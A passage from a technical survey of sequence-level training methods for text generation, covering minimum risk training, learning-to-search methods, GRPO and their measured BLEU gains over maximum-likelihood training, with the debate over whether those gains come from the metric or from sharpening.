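Q(y) = P(y | x)^α / ∑ P(y′ | x)^α, with the sum over all y′ in S

The parameter α controls how sharply Q favours the candidates that the model already finds probable. Its effect is easiest to see in the gradient, which Welleck and Cho (2020) derive in *MLE-Guided Parameter Search for Task Loss Minimization in Neural Sequence Modeling*. The push on a candidate's log-probability is α Q(y) times the amount by which its loss is below the average loss under Q. MRT thus has a baseline built in. For model 1, the pushes are:

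| α | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | +0.013 | −0.010 | −0.003 |
| 1 | +0.100 | −0.100 | 0 |
| 5 | +0.032 | −0.096 | +0.064 |

At α = 5, the update raises the mediocre y₃ twice as strongly as the perfect y₁, because y₁ has less than 1% of the weight. At α = 0.1, the three weights are nearly equal, and the update raises only y₁.

A small α also gives the reference translation more influence on the update. Suppose the reference is a million times less probable than a typical sample, which is common for long sentences. At α = 1 it has almost no influence, but at α = 0.01 its weight is only 13% below the sample's. Since the reference has the best possible loss, the update then raises its probability, much as MLE would. Shen and colleagues also started from an MLE model.

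Welleck and Cho note that MRT does not correct for how it draws its candidates. Probable outputs are more likely to enter the candidate set, and Q then gives them more weight, so their probability counts twice. MRT therefore does not minimise the model's true expected loss, although it has still worked.

### Other ways to choose the candidates

Reward-augmented maximum likelihood, from 2016, draws training sequences from a distribution that favours high rewards and applies the ordinary MLE loss to them. Training does not require the model to generate anything, but it also never exposes the model to its own mistakes. Welleck and Cho add that each task loss needs its own sampling method.

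Wiseman and Rush questioned whether supervised text generation needs random exploration, because the correct prefix is known at every position. Their method, beam-search optimisation, runs beam search during training, with a network that gives whole prefixes a score instead of a probability. The network incurs a loss whenever the reference prefix fails to outscore the lowest-ranked prefix on the beam by a margin of 1, and the search then restarts from the reference prefix. At the last position, the reference must outscore the top-ranked sequence. The loss is multiplied by a factor that is larger when the competing prefix has a low BLEU score. Restarting the beam also lets the program compute all the gradients in one backward pass, so training time grows only with the size of the beam.

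Welleck and Cho's method samples changes to the parameters instead of sampling outputs. Half of the candidate changes are random noise, and the other half are the MLE gradient step plus noise. For each candidate, the method decodes a batch of inputs with the changed network and measures the task loss. It then averages the candidates, giving more weight to those that reduced the loss most. Translation scores improved about as much as with MRT.

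### Comparison with learning to search

| Method | Credit | Starting point | Decoding during training | Outputs generated per sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEARNN | A cost for each token tried | Can start untrained | Greedy | About 500 partial ones for 20 words, with 25 tokens per position |
| MIXER | One score, with a baseline for each position | MLE model | Sampling | 1 |
| Self-critical training | One score difference for all tokens | MLE model | Sampling, with greedy decoding for the baseline | 2 |
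| MRT | One loss per output | MLE model | Sampling | Up to 100 |
| MLE-guided search | One loss per batch | Uses the MLE gradient at every step | Same as at test time | 1 per candidate change, plus 1 |

The four-token example shows the problem with giving every token the same credit. The reference is 1 2 3 4, the greedy output is correct, and the model samples 2 1 3 4, which has a Kendall-tau distance of 1/6. Self-critical training gives all four tokens a weight of −1/6, although 1, 3 and 4 were the best possible choices after the initial 2. Learning to search with reference roll-outs assigns a penalty of 1/6 to the 2 and none to the others. Over many samples, the policy gradient leads to the same result, because outputs that continue with 3 or 4 after the 2 score even worse and have their probability reduced more. But it needs those samples to get there, and the noise grows with the length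 of the sequence.

This also explains why methods that rely on the model's own samples need a pretrained start. They have no good output to learn from until the model samples one. SEARNN can always include the reference token among its candidates and complete the sentence with the reference policy, so at least one of the outcomes it compares is good.

All the sampling methods except MLE-guided search also have a mismatch, because they improve the average score of random samples while users usually see the output of greedy decoding or beam search. Suppose the greedy output has a probability of 0.4 and training raises the average score of the other outputs from 30 to 60. The expected score rises by 18 points, but the greedy output stays the same. Self-critical training reduces this mismatch by using the greedy output's score as the baseline that samples must beat. SEARNN's learned roll-outs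 already use greedy decoding.

SEARNN and MRT differ less in computation than in the number of sequences they use. SEARNN's 500 roll-outs each need 9.5 more words on average, and the reference policy completes half of them without using the network, so the network generates roughly 2,400 words. MRT with 100 samples generates about 2,000, but it also runs the backward pass through all of them, which SEARNN does not. Self-critical training needs far less computation than either, generating about 40 words.

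### Group-relative policy optimisation

In 2024, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has since become the usual way to train language models on problems with checkable answers. It samples a group of G outputs for the same input and compares each score with the group's mean:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The advantage Aᵢ replaces r − b for every token of output i. Two further terms keep the updates small. One removes the incentive to change an output's probability by more than a set fraction before drawing new samples. The other penalises divergence from the starting model.

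*Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (Liang, 2025) compared GRPO with self-critical training, using CIDEr as the reward and five captions per image. Suppose the five captions score 120, 100, 100, 90 and 90, and the greedy caption scores 125. Self-critical training subtracts the greedy caption's score from each of the five, so it would make them all less probable. GRPO subtracts the mean of 100 and divides by the standard deviation of about 11, which gives advantages of 1.8, 0, 0, −0.9 and −0.9, so the best caption becomes more probable.

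The group mean includes the sampled output's own score, which breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on that output. On average, this only multiplies the gradient by 1 − 1/G, a 20% reduction for five samples. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. If the five scores were ten times closer together, the advantages would be the same, so the method puts extra weight on inputs whose samples have similar scores. Like the large α in SEARNN's KL loss, this keeps small differences in BLEU or CIDEr from disappearing. An input gives no training signal if all five scores are equal.

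GRPO scored 2.4 CIDEr points higher than self-critical training on the main dataset. In Liang's runs, validation scores occasionally dropped suddenly under self-critical training but never under GRPO. But the comparison does not show that the group mean caused these improvements, because the number of samples and the two limits on the updates also changed. Liang also tested with beam search, which removes some of the advantage of a greedy baseline.

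MRT compared each candidate's score with the average score of a sampled set nine years before GRPO did. The main difference is that MRT weights the average by the model's probabilities, while GRPO counts every sample equally.

### Learning to search in language model training

GRPO gives every token in an output the same credit, and outputs now often run to thousands of tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, calls credit assignment the shared bottleneck of training on outcome rewards. Many proposed remedies generate new completions from an intermediate point in an output, as learning to search does.

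*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* made the connection explicit in 2023. It started from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard policy gradient method for language models, which uses a critic and limits the size of each update. In PPO, the model being trained writes both the prefix (the roll-in) and the completion (the roll-out), a combination that Chang and colleagues had advised against. In PPO++, a guide model sometimes writes the prefix and the model being trained completes it, so that it practises from good positions it might not reach alone.

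The paper also revised LOLS. The revised version, D²LOLS, trains on the guide's completions first and then switches to PPO++, rather than mixing the two kinds of roll-out, so their signals can't conflict within an update. The results give only weak support for the change. On a task of writing a sentence from given words, CIDEr was 16.96 for D²LOLS, 16.91 for LOLS and 16.91 for PPO, with standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.3. On summarisation, a judge model rated the PPO++ summaries above the human ones 55.0% of the time, against 54.3% for PPO, in a single run. The guide was just the supervised model that training started from, so these experiments don't show what a stronger guide could add.

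Better evidence comes from mathematics, where Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested PPO's critic in *VinePPO*. They sampled five possible next steps of a solution and checked whether the critic rated the best one highest. For most of the training, it did so hardly more often than chance. Their replacement for the critic samples nine completions from the end of each reasoning step and uses the share of correct answers as the value at that point. The credit for a step is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step gets the same credit. Most steps made little or no difference to the chance of success.

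Each training iteration took up to five times as long as with PPO for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and up to twice as long for one with 7 billion. But the models needed so many fewer iterations that the smaller one reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time, and the larger one in about two thirds. Kazemnejad and colleagues argue that it is worth collecting as many samples as possible when the starting policy is random, whereas an already good model benefits more from careful updates.

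Where to restart also matters. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) went back to an earlier step in failed solutions, sampled four new endings and trained only on the tokens of those endings. They sampled another four solutions from the beginning. Restarting at a random step was about as good as GRPO. Asking the model to find its own first mistake and restarting just before it gave the best result on 7 of 10 benchmarks for one model and 6 of 10 for another, though the spread between runs was sometimes large. In their theory, the guarantee for random restarts requires 100 times as many roll-outs if only a tenth of positions leave real room for improvement, which may explain why random restarts are inefficient. According to a stronger model, about half of the restarts the model chose itself came too late and kept the error in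 the prefix.

A variant that needs less computation uses roll-outs to make the reward more reliable. A model can guess the right answer after poor reasoning, or reach a wrong answer after good reasoning. Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, therefore cut each solution after 90% of its reasoning, sampled eight endings and used their average score as the reward. For short correct solutions to hard problems, the new endings were right only 74% of the time. The extra endings roughly doubled the computation needed for sampling, and accuracy on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose to 95.4%, against 91.5% with GRPO. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is little more than one problem, and Qian and colleagues chose which version of each model to report by its score on these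 same tests. The advantage held on average, though, across two models and both mathematics and coding. All tokens in a solution still share one reward, so the method assigns credit within a solution no more finely than before.

| Method | Who writes the prefix | Who completes it | Use of the completions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEARNN | Model or reference policy | Model or reference policy | A cost for each token tried |
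| PPO++ | Guide or model | Model | Policy gradient |
| VinePPO | Model | Model, 9 times per step | Credit for each step |
| Self-located restarts | Model, up to its first mistake | Model, 4 times | Policy gradient on the new endings |
| Double roll-out | Model, first 90% of the reasoning | Model, 8 times | One reward for the whole solution |

Later methods still compare different endings after the same prefix, as learning to search did. They no longer use a cost vector over alternative tokens, and they assign credit to reasoning steps or whole endings instead of single tokens. They also mostly do without a reference policy. A mathematics problem comes with an answer to check against, but that answer does not show how to continue a half-finished solution, so the model has to do the roll-outs itself.

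Other work uses the roll-in without the costs. *MOER* (2026) revives the idea behind MIXER's schedule. The model completes the beginning of an expert solution, and that beginning gets shorter as training goes on. If the completion fails the check, the model trains on the full expert solution instead.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained small models to fix software bugs over many turns. At each turn, either the student or a larger teacher model is randomly chosen to act, with the teacher chosen less often over time. The student learns to imitate what the teacher would have done at every turn, including those where the student acted. Unlike the targets in scheduled sampling, the teacher's actions fit the situation the student has reached. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the students solved 27.3% with 4 billion parameters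 and 29.8% with 8 billion. That was 3.9 and 3.6 points better than the strongest alternative, in which the student always acts and the teacher only grades its tokens. Li and colleagues also tried letting the student begin and the teacher finish, as in AggreVaTe. AggreVaTe scores the teacher's ending to evaluate the student's last choice, but their version only collects more turns to imitate. This did worse than randomly choosing who acts at each turn.

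## How much metric training gains over maximum likelihood

Most of the methods described so far raise BLEU over maximum likelihood training (MLE) of the same network, by 0.1 to 7.2 points. Weak baselines tend to gain most. With the stronger translation models of 2017 and 2018, gains were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8 points, and researchers disagree about how much of that comes from the metric.

### One German–English dataset

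Many groups, including SEARNN's, tested their methods on the German–English data from IWSLT 2014, a collection of TED talk subtitles. Leblond and colleagues compared SEARNN's results with those of MIXER, beam-search optimisation and an actor-critic method. Two other studies applied minimum risk training (MRT) to stronger networks. *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2017) used a convolutional network, and *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) used a transformer. The table lists the results by baseline BLEU score.

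| Method | Network | Decoding | MLE | Trained on BLEU | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIXER | Recurrent, convolutional encoder | Greedy | 17.7 | 20.7 | 3.0 |
| SEARNN | Recurrent, convolutional encoder | Greedy | 17.7 | 20.5 | 2.8 |
| Beam-search optimisation | Recurrent | Greedy | 22.5 | 23.8 | 1.3 |
| MRT | Recurrent | Beam | 23.93 | 26.68 | 2.75 |
| Beam-search optimisation | Recurrent | Beam | 24.03 | 26.36 | 2.33 |
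| SEARNN | Recurrent | Greedy | 24.8 | 26.8 | 2.0 |
| Actor-critic | Recurrent | Greedy | 25.8 | 27.5 | 1.7 |
| SEARNN | Recurrent, with dropout | Greedy | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 |
| MRT | Convolutional | Beam | 32.23 | 32.84 | 0.61 |
| MRT | Transformer | Beam | 34.12 | 34.68 | 0.56 |

The groups split words differently and did not all use exactly the same test sentences, so small differences between rows mean little. The second row also uses the baseline from the MIXER experiment instead of its own. But two comparisons, each made within a single study, show the same decline.

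Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting, added 2.6 points to the MLE model on its own, more than SEARNN did. It also cut SEARNN's advantage over MLE from 2.0 points to 0.8. Part of SEARNN's gain therefore probably came from reducing overfitting, which dropout does with far less computation.

Edunov and colleagues rebuilt the small recurrent baseline from the beam-search optimisation paper and gained 2.75 points with MRT, compared with 0.61 on their own network. They also changed some training settings between the two experiments, so the difference in gains may not come from the network alone. The smaller gain is still well above the standard deviation over five runs, which was about 0.1.

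Metric training gains more over maximum likelihood with greedy decoding than with beam search. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's MRT model gained 1.03 points with greedy decoding and 0.56 with a beam of five, because beam search had already corrected some of the baseline's errors. Metric training can sometimes replace beam search and make decoding faster. Ranzato and colleagues found that MIXER with greedy decoding beat the other methods with beam search on two of three tasks, and it was at least ten times faster than an MLE model with a beam of ten.

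Leblond and colleagues also ran the actor-critic method on their own spelling data, so it can be compared directly with SEARNN. Both methods beat MLE. At 30% noise, the error rate was 18.7% for actor-critic and 17.7% for SEARNN. At 50% noise, the rates were 37.4% and 37.1%, respectively.

### Seven points on Chinese–English

Shen and colleagues reported much larger gains on Chinese–English translation in 2015. They trained a recurrent network on 2.56 million sentence pairs, and minimum risk training (MRT) added between 5.2 and 7.2 BLEU points on five test sets. The largest gain was on the 2003 set, where the score rose from 33.7 to 40.9. MRT added only 1.4 points on English–French (29.9 to 31.3) and 1.6 on English–German (16.5 to 18.0).

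They suggest two reasons for the difference. The Chinese–English data had four reference translations per sentence, while the other two datasets had one. BLEU counts an n-gram as a match if it appears in any reference, so a better wording has more chances to match. Chinese and English are also more distantly related, which may leave more structural errors for training on a sentence-level score to correct. They report no Chinese–English scores against one reference at a time, which would have tested the first explanation.

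A weak baseline may be a third reason. The MLE network scored lower than Moses, an older phrase-based system, on two of the six Chinese–English sets, one of which was the validation set. MRT scored higher than Moses on all six.

A standard technique for translating rare words raised the English–French MRT model's score by another 2.9 points, twice the gain from MRT itself. On English–German, the MRT model with this technique scored 20.45, below the 20.9 that another group's deeper network had already reached with MLE.

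### Larger datasets and stronger models

By 2018, translation models could score much higher before metric training began. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* by Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) trained transformers by maximum likelihood on 4.5 million English–German and 24 million English–Chinese sentence pairs, then continued training each model by policy gradient on BLEU. They averaged results over at least five runs.

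| Training | English–German | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLE | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| Then policy gradient | 27.23 | 34.47 | 24.72 |
| Then policy gradient and MLE together | 27.48 | 34.63 | 25.04 |

The gains are 0.2 to 0.4 points for policy gradient alone and 0.5 to 0.75 for the combination. Edunov and colleagues saw even smaller gains on 35.5 million English–French pairs. MRT added 0.37 points to their convolutional network (40.58 to 40.95). Adding self-attention improved the network by 0.44 points, and the gain from MRT then fell to 0.20.

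In Wu and colleagues' experiments, adding data raised the BLEU score more than training on the metric did. They added 4 million Chinese and 7 million English sentences that had no human translation, and used models to translate them. MLE on the enlarged dataset reached 26.13 for Chinese–English, 1.84 points above the original baseline. Policy gradient then added 0.60, enough for the best published result on that test at the time. It added about 0.3 when only the Chinese or only the English sentences were included, so the gain does not shrink steadily as the baseline improves.

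The baseline also affects the size of the gain in summarisation. Edunov and colleagues cite an earlier headline generator whose score on ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, rose from 32.67 to 36.54 with MRT. Their own network scored 36.53 with likelihood training alone, and MRT on ROUGE-1 raised this to 36.96. Training on two other versions of ROUGE raised the corresponding scores by 0.22 and 0.36.

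### Why the likelihood loss stays in the mix

In both studies, metric training worked best when likelihood training continued alongside it. On German–English with five candidates per sentence, Edunov and colleagues gained 0.24 points from MRT alone and 0.64 from a weighted sum of the two losses. The best weight on the likelihood loss was 0.3, which Wu and colleagues also chose for policy gradient. Across the four comparisons, training on the metric alone produced between 38% and 69% of the gain from combining the losses.

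A better starting model can also gain more. In experiments by Edunov and colleagues, MRT raised a model trained with plain MLE from 31.74 to 32.07 and one trained with label smoothing from 32.21 to 32.85. They attribute the larger gain to the label-smoothed model's less concentrated probabilities. This fits how MRT works, since it can only compare outputs that differ.

Other refinements made little difference. Wu and colleagues tried rewarding each word by the change in BLEU it caused, instead of using one score for the whole sentence, but this changed the results by no more than 0.05 points. A learned baseline, which MIXER's inventors had considered important, changed them by no more than 0.04.

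The two studies got opposite results on whether to generate outputs with beam search or sampling. Edunov and colleagues got better results with beam search at every number of candidates they tested, but Wu and colleagues did better with sampling, by about 0.2 points. This may be because their methods use the outputs differently. MRT only has to rank a fixed set of candidates, while the policy gradient formula assumes random samples from the model, which a beam's top candidates are not.

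### The case for sharpening

*On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) argues that policy gradient training could raise BLEU for reasons unrelated to the reward. The model trains on its own samples, which are mostly tokens it already assigns high probability. Training may therefore just concentrate probability on those tokens, which the paper calls the peakiness effect.

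This can happen even if every output gets the same reward. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9. Nine times out of ten, the program samples this token and raises its logit by 0.1 units, and otherwise it samples another token and lowers the logit by 0.9 units. The average change is zero, as policy gradient theory requires, but nine updates out of ten make the leading token more likely. A translation model rarely sees the same context often enough to get the large decrease that would offset these increases.

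Choshen and colleagues first ran simulations with one softmax layer over 30,715 tokens, starting from the probabilities of a real transformer. They gave one target token a reward of 2, the ten initially most likely tokens a reward of 1, and all others zero. Policy gradient made the target the most probable token within 100,000 steps only if it started as the second most probable. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly changed even after a million steps. The simulations used a learning rate about a thousand times higher than usual and a noise-free reward.

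Real models often start from such positions. Their German–English transformer already ranked the reference token first in about two thirds of contexts, and fourth or lower in about half of the rest. After policy gradient training on BLEU, more reference tokens ranked first and fewer ranked second, while the other top ranks showed little consistent change.

Choshen and colleagues found that training with a constant reward of 1 raised BLEU about as much as training with BLEU as the reward. The pretrained model scored 30.31, the one trained on BLEU 30.73, and the one with the constant reward 30.72. Training on BLEU also reduced the average entropy of the next-token distribution from 3.45 to 2.82, which means the model became more certain. The researchers concluded that the improvement was probably due to this sharpening or similar side effects, and noted that reranking a model's outputs might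 be an easier way to adjust the likeliest tokens.

They also gave a one-parameter example in which MRT fails to maximise the expected reward. The expected reward peaks at 0.5625 when the parameter is 0.25, but MRT settles at about 0.295, where the expected reward is about 0.5605. The loss is negligible here, but they point out that other parametrisations can move the two parameter values much further apart.

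### The reply

Choshen and colleagues had rewarded their model on the same data it was pretrained on, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer suspected that the reward had made no difference because the model had little left to learn. They therefore compared two starting models, one already trained on the TED talks and the other on 3.9 million sentence pairs from a different collection. They then trained both with BLEU rewards on the TED data, running each setting three times.

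The model already trained on the data gained at most 0.56 points, and 0.12 with the simplest policy gradient method. The other model started at 20.35 and gained up to 6.7 points. The table shows this second model's results with a beam size of five. The last two columns give the change, in percentage points, in the average probability of the model's top token and of the reference token.

| Reward or method | BLEU | Top token | Reference token |
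| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant reward | 20.35 | +52.1 | −12.3 |
| BLEU, more varied samples (temperature 1.2) | 21.58 | +35.7 | +8.2 |
| BLEU | 22.62 | +40.0 | +9.5 |
| BLEU, rescaled to between −0.5 and 0.5 | 23.50 | +39.7 | +9.8 |
| BLEU, less varied samples (temperature 0.8) | 23.82 | +43.0 | +10.2 |
| BLEU minus a running average | 24.53 | +42.8 | +10.3 |
| MRT, 5 samples | 27.08 | +48.2 | +12.6 |

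Training with a constant reward sharpened the model more than anything else in the table, but it lowered the probability of the reference tokens and didn't raise BLEU. At a tenth of the learning rate, it raised BLEU by 0.09 points. Sharpening alone is therefore not enough to produce the gains.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer also write that BLEU gains do not depend on sharpening. Their results support this less clearly. Among the six runs with an informative reward, the sharper models mostly scored higher, and less varied samples gave a sharper model and a better BLEU score. But the order of the BLEU scores matches the last column exactly. An informative reward seems to sharpen the model around better tokens, so sharpening and BLEU gains occur together.

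The gain of 0.41 BLEU points that Choshen and colleagues got from a constant reward remains unexplained, even after Kiegeland and Kreutzer's reply. When Kiegeland and Kreutzer tried a constant reward on the model already trained on the data, its top token's probability rose by only 1% in relative terms, compared with 25% for the BLEU reward. Because the constant reward barely sharpened the model's output distribution, this experiment cannot show whether sharpening raises BLEU.

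Kiegeland and Kreutzer's MRT model gained a point with greedy decoding on familiar data, so training must have changed which tokens were most probable. If it had only made each distribution more concentrated, without changing the most probable token, the greedy output would have stayed the same.

The studies also disagree on the effect of subtracting a baseline from the reward. Choshen and colleagues found that subtracting a constant to make the average reward zero stopped the model from learning, and they took this as a sign that the reward wasn't causing the gains. In the reply, subtracting a running average of the rewards added almost 2 points.

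### Practice on the model's own output

Metric training usually differs from MLE in another way, because the model trains on its own output. To separate this from the use of the metric, one can compare MIXER with scheduled sampling, which gives the same practice but doesn't use the metric. Ranzato and colleagues tested both:

| Task and metric | MLE | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
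| Translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |
| Summaries, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |

Training the model on its own words with a likelihood loss achieved 80% of MIXER's gain on translation and about a quarter on captions, but made the model worse on summaries. The translation figure may depend on the very weak baseline, since Leblond and colleagues got no improvement from scheduled sampling on the same data with a baseline 7 points higher. Ranzato and colleagues also tried feeding the model a weighted mixture of its most likely previous words, again with a likelihood loss, which added only 0.03 points on translation.

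SEARNN's translation experiment, by contrast, used reference prefixes throughout, so the model never trained on how to continue after its own mistakes. The model's output affected training only through the roll-outs that determined the costs. The model still gained 2 points, or 0.8 with dropout, and training on its own prefixes cannot explain that gain.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer also trained the model on its own translations of the TED sentences as if they were correct, without a reward. This sharpened its output distribution about as much as training with the BLEU reward did, but the gain was at most 0.1 points. New input sentences and the model's own translations of them were therefore not enough without information about which translations were good.

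### Extra training

Metric training nearly always starts from a finished MLE model and continues for many more updates, so some of the gain could come from the extra updates rather than the change of loss. Shen and colleagues' learning curves are evidence against this for Chinese–English. The MLE model's validation score peaked after about 20 hours and then fell sharply, so longer MLE training would have made it worse.

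Edunov and colleagues ran a more closely controlled comparison on English–French. They continued training their best model on only the news-commentary part of the data, which resembles the test set, once with the likelihood loss and once with MRT.

| Further training | Validation | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.24 | 41.02 |
| Likelihood, news commentary | 34.51 | 41.26 |
| MRT, all data | 34.30 | 41.22 |
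| MRT, news commentary | 34.50 | 41.47 |

On the test set, continuing to train with the likelihood loss accounted for 0.24 of the 0.45-point gain, and MRT added the other 0.21. MRT added nothing on the validation set.

Wu and colleagues lack such a control for their basic result. In the second stage they tried weights from 0 to 0.9 on the likelihood loss, but not 1, which would have been continued MLE. Their experiments with added English sentences do show what the extra data contributed. Using them only in the policy gradient stage scored 25.15, and using them in MLE without policy gradient scored 25.24.

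Metric training helps most when the model has much to learn and there are no reference translations to train on directly. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiment on TED data, fine-tuning on references with likelihood reached 29.38 BLEU, and MRT achieved three quarters of that improvement from BLEU scores alone. Kiegeland and Kreutzer see potential for MRT where people can rate translations but nobody has written references. Their experiment only simulated this situation, because calculating BLEU still required the references.

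### Training time

Shen and colleagues' cluster of 20 GPUs processed 20,000 batches an hour with MLE and 13,000 with MRT. Most of the improvement from MRT came within about 30 hours. Training the MLE model first took 20 hours, so the whole process took about two and a half times as long as MLE alone.

Generating outputs takes most of the extra time. Edunov and colleagues tried generating all the candidates once, before training, which let them process data 26 times faster. But the gain fell from 0.64 to 0.23 points, because the model soon learned to rank the old candidates correctly and made new mistakes that those candidates did not contain.

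In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiments, policy gradient with one sample took less computation per step than MRT with five and needed about as many steps, but its scores fluctuated more during training. On unfamiliar data, MRT finished 2.5 points ahead of the best standard single-sample version.

### BLEU as a reward for language models

Large language models have revived the question because developers usually train them first by MLE on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then to score well on a learned reward model. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) replaced the reward model with BLEU, which scored each answer against a reference answer. It used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to train three small open models from 2024 on 5,000 instructions, mostly writing tasks.

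BLEU is a more plausible reward here than it sounds. On chatbot conversations that users had judged, BLEU scores computed against five reference answers from strong models matched the users' preference 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always picking the longer answer.

Another language model judged the outputs on four instruction-following benchmarks, so the evaluation measures how useful the reward was rather than how much BLEU rose. The table gives the average scores.

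| Starting model | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Random reward | BLEU reward | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 25.8 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 35.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | Not tested | 32.2 | 31.6 |

Training on BLEU beat supervised fine-tuning by 4.6 and 1.6 points on the two Qwen models and trailed it by 1.0 on Llama. The random reward, a control like the constant reward in the translation experiments, raised the larger Qwen model's score by 1 point and lowered the smaller one's by more than 4, so the information in BLEU matters.

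The amount of training differs, however. Each method went through the 5,000 instructions once, but supervised fine-tuning made about 156 updates with 32 instructions each, while GRPO made 1,250 updates with 4 instructions each and eight answers per instruction. Supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate five times higher, which offsets some of the difference. Chang, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a completely fair comparison is difficult.

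They also found that BLEU worked best on instructions where the starting model's answers had scored lowest. This agrees with Kiegeland and Kreutzer's finding that a reward helps most when the model is far from the references. BLEU also scored answers up to 48 times faster than a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

For translation, *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) trained language models with reinforcement learning on a reward that combines quality metrics with a check of the output format. The models could write out their reasoning before translating, which might also have helped, but the paper attributes the gains mainly to the reinforcement learning itself, not to the reasoning or to longer output. The choice of metric had a large effect on the result.

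## What happens on other metrics when one is optimised

Most of the gains in the previous section were in BLEU, by models trained on BLEU. To see how training on one metric affects the others, researchers train a separate model on each of several metrics and score every model on all of them. The results form a table with one row per training metric and one column per test metric.

Each column shows whether the model trained on that metric scores best on it. Each row shows how training on one metric changed the others, compared with maximum likelihood training (MLE). If another metric falls below its MLE score, the gain on the trained metric came with a loss on that metric.

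### Word ordering

The metrics conflict most sharply in Saparina and Osokin's word-ordering experiment. The model has to output exactly the words it receives, so it can only make mistakes in their order.

| Training | Kendall-tau distance (lower is better) | BLEU (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MLE | 15.20 | 53.98 |
| Kendall-tau costs | 14.30 | 50.74 |
| BLEU costs | 15.19 | 55.19 |

The model trained on a given metric scores best on that metric. But training on the Kendall-tau distance lowered BLEU by 3.2 points, and training on BLEU left the Kendall-tau distance unchanged. The Kendall-tau gain is also small in absolute terms. In a 12-word caption, which has 66 word pairs, the MLE model would put about 10.0 pairs in the wrong order and the Kendall-tau model about 9.4.

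The two metrics disagree about how to recover from a mistake. Suppose the reference is "two dogs race across the wet green grass" and the model has skipped a word and written "two dogs across". It still has to place "race" somewhere:

| Rest of the sentence | Inverted pairs | BLEU, unsmoothed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| race the wet green grass | 1 of 28 | 44 |
| the wet green grass race | 5 of 28 | 61 |

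Each word placed before "race" adds an inversion, so the Kendall-tau distance favours inserting "race" immediately. BLEU favours leaving "race" until the end, which keeps the phrase "across the wet green grass" unbroken.

BLEU and Kendall-tau also differ in how heavily they penalise small ordering errors. Swapping two neighbouring words in the middle of a 12-word caption inverts 1 of its 66 word pairs, but breaks 3 of the 11 bigrams, 4 of the 10 trigrams and 5 of the 9 four-grams. A model trained on the Kendall-tau distance can therefore reduce that distance by moving one word much closer to its proper place while introducing several such swaps, which will lower its BLEU score.

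Conversely, training on BLEU can produce longer correct phrases without reducing the number of inversions, because BLEU ignores where a matching phrase stands in the sentence. Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010), in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, point out that rearranging the matching n-grams around any break does not change the score. The eight-token example in the opening section, with its two halves swapped, is an extreme case. Saparina and Osokin did not analyse their models' outputs, so this explanation rests on the definitions of the metrics.

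The experiment also favoured the Kendall-tau distance because the reference roll-outs for both kinds of cost used the policy that is optimal for that distance. After "two dogs across", this policy completes the candidate "the" as "two dogs across the race wet green grass". With add-one smoothing, that sentence has a BLEU score of 42, against 55 for the completion of "race". The BLEU costs therefore favour "race" too, although "the" can lead to a score of 68 if "race" comes last.

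The model itself completed half of the sequences, which reduces this effect. Still, the BLEU-trained model partly learned to produce outputs that score well on Kendall-tau distance. A reference policy designed for BLEU might have raised BLEU by more than 1.2 points, and might also have worsened the Kendall-tau distance.

### Translation and code

The conflict disappears in Saparina and Osokin's other two tasks, where they compared BLEU costs with costs from their simplified METEOR.

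| Training | Translation, METEOR | Translation, BLEU | Code, METEOR | Code, BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLE | 36.73 | 38.71 | 70.42 | 51.46 |
| METEOR costs | 37.87 | 39.86 | 76.29 | 59.60 |
| BLEU costs | 37.76 | 40.52 | 75.84 | 60.69 |

Training with costs from any one of the metrics raises the scores on all of them. Each score is highest when the costs come from the same metric, but for METEOR the advantage is only 0.11 in translation and 0.45 in code. BLEU costs achieved 90% of the METEOR gain from METEOR costs in translation and 92% in code. METEOR costs achieved a smaller share of the BLEU gain from BLEU costs, 64% in translation and 88% in code.

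Saparina and Osokin attribute the small differences to the difficulty of these tasks, in which many factors affect training. A more specific reason is that the model has to choose the words as well as order them. Both metrics reward words that match the reference, so a model that learns to pick better words improves on both. Word ordering lacks this shared source of improvement because every output already contains the right words.

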